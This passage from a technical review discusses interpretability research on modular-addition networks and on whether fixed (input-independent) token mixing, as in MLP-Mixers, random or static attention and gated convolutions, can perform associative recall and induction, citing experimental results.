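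Learned attention doesn't guarantee the Clock pattern. After several attempts, the researchers obtained a very wide network with fully learned attention that counted as Pizza by both measures. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, met the threshold for circular embeddings. The two algorithms therefore describe a minority of the networks that solved the task.

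### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP doubles the angle, but for the transformers they did so by running it on all the inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, set out to explain how the weights produce the doubling. Their transformers use a constant attention weight of ½, and the scores are approximately

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_i V_{ci}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_i(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_i(b)\right)$$

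Here $r_i(a)$ is what the number $a$ contributes to hidden unit $i$, and $V_{ci}$ is that unit's effect on the score of $c$; both can be computed from the weights.

Most hidden units turned out to use a single circle. The input to such a unit varies as a cosine with some phase $\phi_i$, and its effect on the scores varies as a cosine with almost exactly twice that phase. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving out the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which all units of that circle share, the sum over the units approximates an integral:

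$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each hidden unit supplies one rectangle under the curve. The unit's phase determines the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The angle doubles because a shift of w(a+b)/2 in the input phase corresponds to a shift of w(a+b) in the output phase.

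Using this explanation, Yip and colleagues could bound the error of the approximation for every input without running the network on any of them. The work grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For the model they studied most closely, the proved bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the circle. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation is at least partly correct, but the actual errors, which they found by trying all inputs, were much smaller, at 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because they couldn't efficiently account for errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel, so even here the weights are not fully explained.

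They repeated the analysis on 151 models trained from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The phases were doubled accurately on all circles in 78 of those 100, and evenly spread in 54. The account therefore fits many of the networks well, but not all.

Yip and colleagues also found that the complete scores of their main constant-attention model fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. Most hidden units have a small second component at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

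$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This term favours the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the main mechanism fails. A network can produce Clock-like scores without multiplying anything in its attention layer, so the scores alone aren't enough to identify the mechanism.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an even simpler network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through one hidden layer. They trained it with ReLU for p = 23, then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with an absolute value or a square, but fell to about 4%, close to guessing, with a cube or no activation function. The network depends on the part of ReLU that has the same value for x and −x, and the rest largely cancels across hidden units.

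Squaring turns the hidden layer into a bilinear layer whose two factors are the same, so the whole network becomes a polynomial. If the hidden units are spread evenly over all frequencies and phases, the score of candidate c is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\bigl([c = 2a]+[c=2b]\bigr)$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the correct answer 8 gets 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 get 4.75, and every other number gets −1. This is a complete description of a network with fixed mixing, including its mistakes in waiting, though it applies to an idealised version of the trained weights. What made it possible was replacing the activation function, since the mixing was already a plain sum.

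### Does learned attention use a different algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, question whether the two kinds of network differ as much as Zhong and colleagues thought. They found that most first-layer hidden units in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer receive the same simple input, one cosine in a plus one cosine in b. They argue that all these networks follow one general scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and combining several frequencies leaves only the correct one. The number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

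*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) tested the Clock account more directly. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to the MLP would form a circle, with one point for each sum. In networks with learned attention, they instead formed a filled disc, as the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm do. They also formed a disc in a trained Clock model that Zhong and colleagues published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the disc.

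The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. In their view, learned attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, and only a few hidden units receive a term that depends on a and b jointly. A network that joins the two embeddings end to end before the MLP, instead of adding them, learned a clearly different shape, a torus. This suggests that whether the embeddings are added matters more for the shape than whether the attention is learned.

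However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all combinations of inputs and outputs, the values for networks with constant and learned attention overlapped but differed considerably on average. They give strong evidence that both kinds of network pass a similar disc to the MLP, but weaker evidence on whether the small joint terms in learned attention affect the final answer.

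*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses the older account, describing the standard transformer for this task as using the Clock algorithm, with attention and the MLP together combining the angles. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, while Yip and colleagues describe the Clock's MLP as multiplying its inputs. After several years of work on a one-layer network, researchers still disagree about which component does the main calculation.

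### What constant attention saves the analyst

If Zhong and colleagues are right, constant attention moves the nonlinear combination of a and b from the attention layer into the MLP. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, little moves, because the MLP was already doing nearly all of it. Either way, almost everything that is hard to explain in the constant-attention network is in its MLP. The network's token mixing was known exactly before training began, but an explanation, based on the weights, of how its MLP doubles the angle came a year and a half after the Pizza algorithm, and the proved bounds are still about ten times larger than the actual errors.

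Constant attention helped with that account. The mixing is a fixed sum, so the input to each hidden unit splits into a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, and Yip and colleagues could study the ReLU on its own. With learned attention, both parts would also contain attention weights that change with the input. Fixed mixing therefore leaves one nonlinear component to analyze instead of two, but most of the work went into analyzing the one that remained, the ReLU.

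### Operands that have to be found

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for fixed mixing. The two input numbers are always in the same places and both always matter, so the constant mixing matrix doesn't have to represent any choice between positions. The networks also have only one layer, so understanding them doesn't require tracing a signal through repeated mixing and nonlinear steps.

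Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) removed the first of these advantages in *Assign and Add*. Their inputs assign numbers to letters and end with a sum to compute. For example, if c is 1, b is 17 and a is 42, then b + 19 is 36. Random padding changes where the assignments appear. A two-layer transformer with learned attention reached over 98% accuracy, including on sums left out of training.

The attention layers and the MLP do separate parts of the work. Much like an induction head, the two attention layers match each letter in the question to its earlier assignment and fetch the number. The researchers traced this in the QK matrices of both layers. The MLP then receives approximately the sum of two vectors, one for each number, as it would under constant attention. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar division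 of work in a transformer that adds three values modulo 23.

To check this, Exoo and colleagues bypassed the attention patterns and gave the MLP the summed vectors for every pair of numbers. The MLP answered correctly for 99.94% of the pairs. Once the transformer has found the numbers, a fixed sum followed by an MLP is enough to add them. It needs input-dependent mixing to find them, because the position of the right number changes from one input to the next.

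## What fixed mixing cannot do, and what that means for the argument

Many tasks in language, like the sums in *Assign and Add*, require a model to find something whose position varies. If fixed mixers can't do these tasks, the argument for fixed mixing relies on an unfair comparison, because a model that does less ought to be easier to understand.

### Associative recall and induction

Associative recall is the simplest test of this ability. The input lists keys with their values and then repeats one key, and the model has to return that key's value. After A 4 B 3 C 6 B, the answer is 3. Induction, the task that induction heads perform, is the same operation in running text. If an article has already named Tim Rice, the model should predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again.

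A single fixed mixing matrix M can't look up the value paired with a queried key, because the position of that value depends on the query. In A 4 B 7 A, the output at position 5 should be the 4 from position 2, and in A 4 B 7 B it should be the 7 from position 4. The fifth row of M is the same for both sequences, so the weights on the 4 and the 7 don't change with the query.

More layers don't help if all of them are linear. In a linear network, the score for answering 4 minus the score for answering 7 is a sum of five numbers, one per position, and each number depends only on the token at that position. Four inputs are enough to show the problem:

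| Input | Correct answer | Required sign of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 B 7 A | 4 | Positive |
| A 4 B 7 B | 7 | Negative |
| B 4 A 7 A | 7 | Negative |
| B 4 A 7 B | 4 | Positive |

Together, the two inputs with the answer 4 contain the same tokens at each position as the two inputs with the answer 7. The sums for the two pairs must therefore have equal totals, but one total has to be positive and the other negative.

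This limit applies only to linear networks. In practice, fixed mixers also contain channel MLPs or gates, which can compare tokens after the mixing step combines them.

Even in a transformer, only part of the work needs input-dependent mixing. In an induction circuit, one step marks each token with the identity of the token before it. This step always reads from one position to the left, so a fixed matrix can do it. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that a transformer with a single attention layer fails at associative recall but succeeds once given a simple convolution, which mixes nearby tokens with fixed weights.

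In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found this division of work in Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. They changed a key in the input so that the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activations at one position between the two layers. In both Based and an ordinary transformer, restoring the activations at the value's position brought back the right answer. So the first layer, which is a convolution in Based, had already stored the key there.

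### Random mixing matrices

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested what a language model loses when its token mixing does not depend on the input. Their model, MixiT, is a transformer whose attention patterns are random matrices that stay fixed during training and across inputs. Training still adjusts the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs.

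The paper also includes a control, Frozen-QK, which freezes only the query and key weights at their random starting values but still computes its attention patterns from the input. If MixiT fails at a task and Frozen-QK succeeds, the cause is the fixed mixing rather than the lack of trained query and key weights.

The retrieval task is associative recall with up to 30 pairs. In k-hop induction, the model must repeat the induction step k times. For example, with two hops and the input "adcada", the final "a" leads to "d", because "d" followed the previous "a". That "d" leads to "c", because "c" followed the previous "d", so the answer is "c". The table gives perplexities, converted from the reported log perplexities, and lower is better.

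| Task | Standard transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket balancing | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
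| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

MixiT did no better at retrieval than a model that guessed among the values in the input. Such a model would be right about 13% of the time, because the number of pairs varied randomly from 1 to 30. MixiT matched the standard transformer on tasks where it didn't have to look anything up. In the addition tasks, each digit or number is always in the same position. A review's sentiment depends mostly on which words it contains, so a rough mixture of all of them is enough.

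In language modelling, MixiT's perplexity was more than two and a half times as high as the standard transformer's on both datasets. The difference looks small on a log scale, and Dong and colleagues are surprised by how close MixiT comes.

Frozen-QK solved the retrieval task by forming an induction circuit. Its query and key weights stayed random, but training could adjust the vectors that those weights compare. Frozen-QK shows that fixed parameters do not imply fixed coefficients, because it has more fixed parameters than an ordinary transformer but its mixing coefficients still change with every input.

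Baherwani and colleagues found further evidence that the choice of routes matters for tasks like these. They took a language model that had just learned to continue a repeated sequence and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the preceding checkpoint. The earlier model gained most of the ability, although its other components were unchanged.

Dong and colleagues say MixiT fails because fixed mixing is linear in the input and the induction function isn't. The mixing step is linear, but MixiT also has trained, nonlinear MLPs, so the failure doesn't follow from linearity alone. The experiment also doesn't show what trained fixed mixing could do, because MixiT's mixing isn't trained. In the FNet experiments, trained mixing matrices did much better than random ones.

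### Trained patterns that ignore the input

*Deconstructing Attention* fills this gap by training the fixed patterns. Its language models have about 500 million parameters and 24 layers. In one version, the queries and keys come from the same random vectors for every input. In another, they come from one fixed passage of text. Both versions train the query and key matrices, so the model learns its attention patterns but applies the same ones to every input.

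Some models used these patterns in every layer, and others used them only in alternate layers, with standard attention in the rest. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The final column is the average score on seven tests of language understanding, on which guessing scores 39.9%.

| Attention | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
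| Standard in every layer | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Fixed in every layer, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| Fixed in every layer, from a text | 79.1 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed in alternate layers, from random vectors | 39.3 | 22.0% | 49.8% |
| Fixed in alternate layers, from a text | 38.5 | 20.3% | 52.6% |

Training the patterns therefore doesn't remove the problem. With fixed patterns in every layer, perplexity more than doubled and the models could almost never complete a LAMBADA passage. Scores on the seven tests barely fell, so a benchmark average can hide the decline. With fixed patterns in only half the layers, most of the decline disappeared.

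Standard attention in a quarter of the layers was enough for competitive results. When the researchers kept it only in the last layer, or only in the first and last, the version based on random vectors held up on other measures, but its LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the standard layers help by keeping the other layers' attention scores from growing too large. The standard layers may also be the ones that look up information from earlier in the text.

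Input dependence isn't sufficient either. Another variant computes queries and keys from each token's original embedding instead of its current vector. A model using this variant in every layer had a WikiText perplexity of 79.9 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 3.3%, only slightly better than the fixed patterns. This is likely because an original embedding contains no information about the preceding token, so attention can find an earlier copy of the current word but not the word that came after it.

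### Fixed filters with gates

Gates can make up for some of what a fixed mixing matrix lacks, but the price rises with the length of the input. The main theoretical work on this is Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, which studies gated convolutions. These models mix tokens with fixed filters and multiply the result by a signal from the current token. Their simplest version, BaseConv, computes

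$$(XW + b_1) \odot (h * X + b_2)$$

where h∗X is the convolution. This closely resembles gMLP's gating unit without its GELU, except that each channel has its own filter and the weights depend only on the distance between two tokens.

A filter that reads only from three positions back brings the token there to the current position, where the gate can compare it with the current token. But in associative recall the matching key may be at any distance. Since each channel's filter is fixed, covering more distances takes more channels or more layers.

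In theory, attention can solve associative recall with several queries using a constant number of layers and a number of parameters that doesn't depend on the input's length. BaseConv, whose filters are fixed, can also solve it, but in the construction that shows this, the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the input's length, and the number of layers grows slowly too. If the filters can depend on the input, a constant number of layers is enough when the distances between keys and queries take only a limited number of values.

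In experiments with two-layer models and inputs of 64 to 512 tokens, attention with 64 channels solved the recall task at every length. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when they had at least as many channels as the input had tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto later found that these comparisons had exaggerated the difference, because recurrent and convolutional models learn recall only within a narrow range of learning rates. More careful tuning improved these models considerably, but Hyena, a gated convolution, still did much worse than attention when it had few channels.

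Having enough channels also doesn't guarantee success. Arora, Rathi and colleagues used inputs of fewer than 70 tokens, and with 256 channels BaseConv assigned the correct answer a probability of only 8.5%. Hyena reached 29.9%, while attention reached 100% with as few as 32 channels.

The weakness also appears in ordinary text. *Zoology* looks at word pairs that repeat within a passage but are uncommon in the training data. The second tokens of these repeated pairs made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between gated convolutions and attention. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

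Adding attention to just three layers of a 360-million-parameter BaseConv model, and only for tokens that had appeared before, lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, compared with 9.44 for a similar transformer. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens instead made the model worse, so the benefit came from using input-dependent mixing where recall might be needed.

### Heads that barely respond to the input

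Despite these results, one could argue for some fixed mixing. If much of a transformer's attention hardly changes from one input to the next, a model could use fixed mixing for that part and input-dependent mixing for the rest.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* with a method called PAPA, which replaces a head's attention pattern with its average over many texts. They applied it to BERT and two related models, training only a small classifier on top. Fixing every head lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average, but fixing half of the heads lowered them little or not at all.

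In about 90% of the averaged patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% of the patterns put most of their weight on special marker tokens. The average loss in performance does not show how much the results varied between tasks. In one model, sentiment accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.87, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Models that originally performed better lost more, which suggests that better models make more use of input-dependent attention. None of the tasks required the model to generate text.

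Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, extended the idea to models that do generate text. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's pattern varied between inputs. They replaced the least variable heads' patterns with their averages and then continued training. They store each fixed pattern as two vectors, α and ρ. For a token at position i and an earlier or equal position j,

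$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j+\rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{\alpha_k+\rho_{i-k}}}$$

The vector α records how much attention each position receives overall, and ρ records how attention depends on distance. Together they take 8,192 numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens, instead of about 8.4 million. Compressing the patterns this way changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%, so a reader of the weights gets both an exact pattern and a short description of it.

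Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with 1 billion. Fixing 50% raised it by about 2.5% and 2.0%. The continued training was important, because perplexity rose by 8.2% when the researchers fixed the heads only at the end. Using this method to make an existing transformer partly fixed therefore takes more training and still raises perplexity.

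Li and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model to recall values from inputs with eight pairs, then tested them on inputs with 64. The version with 25% of its heads fixed scored 54.4%, while ordinary attention and two versions with heads removed scored 26–29%. This doesn't conflict with MixiT's failure, because three quarters of that version's heads still responded to the input.

A small rise in perplexity after heads are fixed also doesn't show that the fixed heads do much. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing the quarter of the heads that affected the loss least raised perplexity by only about 0.7%. But the fixed patterns do contribute something in the smaller model, where fixing half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5% and removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%.

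### Does fixed mixing make models readable or just less capable?

For language, the evidence supports the view that fixed mixers are readable because they do less. Models with the same mixing for every input did well on tasks where information always takes the same route and badly on tasks where the content determines the route. In the gMLP ablation, perplexity also improved most when the mixing became input-dependent. A row of M is a short description partly because it leaves out any rule for choosing a source.

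This reading applies less well to images, where DynaMixer gained little from input-dependent matrices. It also overstates how readable fixed mixers are. A ResMLP's mixing matrices can't look up a key, but its channel MLPs are as hard to analyse as a transformer's.

The other reading is that partly fixed models gain readable parts while losing little performance. Li and colleagues showed that the loss is small in speed, memory and accuracy, but didn't test whether the models became easier to explain. Any such gain would probably be modest, because if a quarter of the heads in each of two layers are fixed, only one in sixteen of the paths that go through a head in both layers passes through two fixed heads.

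The fixed heads were already among the easiest to understand. They were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely, much like the six heads in GPT-2 Small whose softmax denominators analysts could treat as nearly constant. Fixing them helps weight-based analysis by replacing a rough approximation with an exact statement about every input. But the harder heads, which look things up, stay input-dependent, and analysts still need QK attributions or a similar method to understand them.

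### Selection inside the channels

Some networks with fixed mixing do learn to select. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave models eight labelled points followed by an unlabelled one from the same cluster as some of them. The model had to return that cluster's label, even for clusters absent from training. With enough computation, MLP-Mixers made almost no errors, as did transformers and plain MLPs. The tasks were small, with unlimited training data and only eight coordinates per point, so the result doesn't show that Mixers could do the same in language.

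Their Mixer combines positions linearly and then applies ReLU. Because a linear network can't solve associative recall, any selection in such a model must involve its nonlinear steps, which in a ResMLP are the channel MLPs.

To select a value, a channel MLP has to compare the query with a key and then let the value through if they match. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show how four ReLU units can make the comparison. If q and k are the two vectors and u is a vector of ones, their network computes

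$$|u\cdot(q+k)| - \rho\,|u\cdot(q-k)|$$

If q and k are equal, the second term disappears and the result is positive. If they are independent random vectors, the result is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is about 94% for ρ = 10. Each hidden unit gives the two vectors equal or opposite weights, so the comparison is easy to recognise in the weights.

Networks developed this arrangement when their hidden weights changed substantially during training. It was much weaker when the hidden weights stayed close to their random starting values, although those networks could still learn the task with many more examples. Whether a comparison inside an MLP can be read from the weights therefore depends on how the network was trained.

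Letting the value through is simpler. Suppose m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the value v lies between 0 and 10. Then ReLU(v + 10m − 10) equals v when the keys match and 0 when they don't.

With several pairs, a network built this way needs a copy of both steps for each pair, and separate channels to keep the pairs' values from mixing. Attention applies the matching rule to every pair of positions using a single matrix G. An analyst of the fixed mixer would have to find each copy of the rule among the channel MLP's other weights, while M would show only that the last position receives something from all the pairs.

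Baherwani and colleagues suggest a similar reason why MLP-Mixer did worse than a transformer on cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Mixer has to learn the pattern of neighbours separately at every position, while attention can represent it once.

This construction is only one possibility, and nobody seems to have worked out how a trained Mixer or ResMLP performs recall. Hyena's behaviour suggests that they might do it differently from transformers. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues repeated their restoration experiment on Hyena, restoring the value's position didn't help. Only restoring the query's position recovered the original performance, so Hyena's first layer had already combined the key and value at the query's position, without the intermediate step that makes induction heads recognisable.
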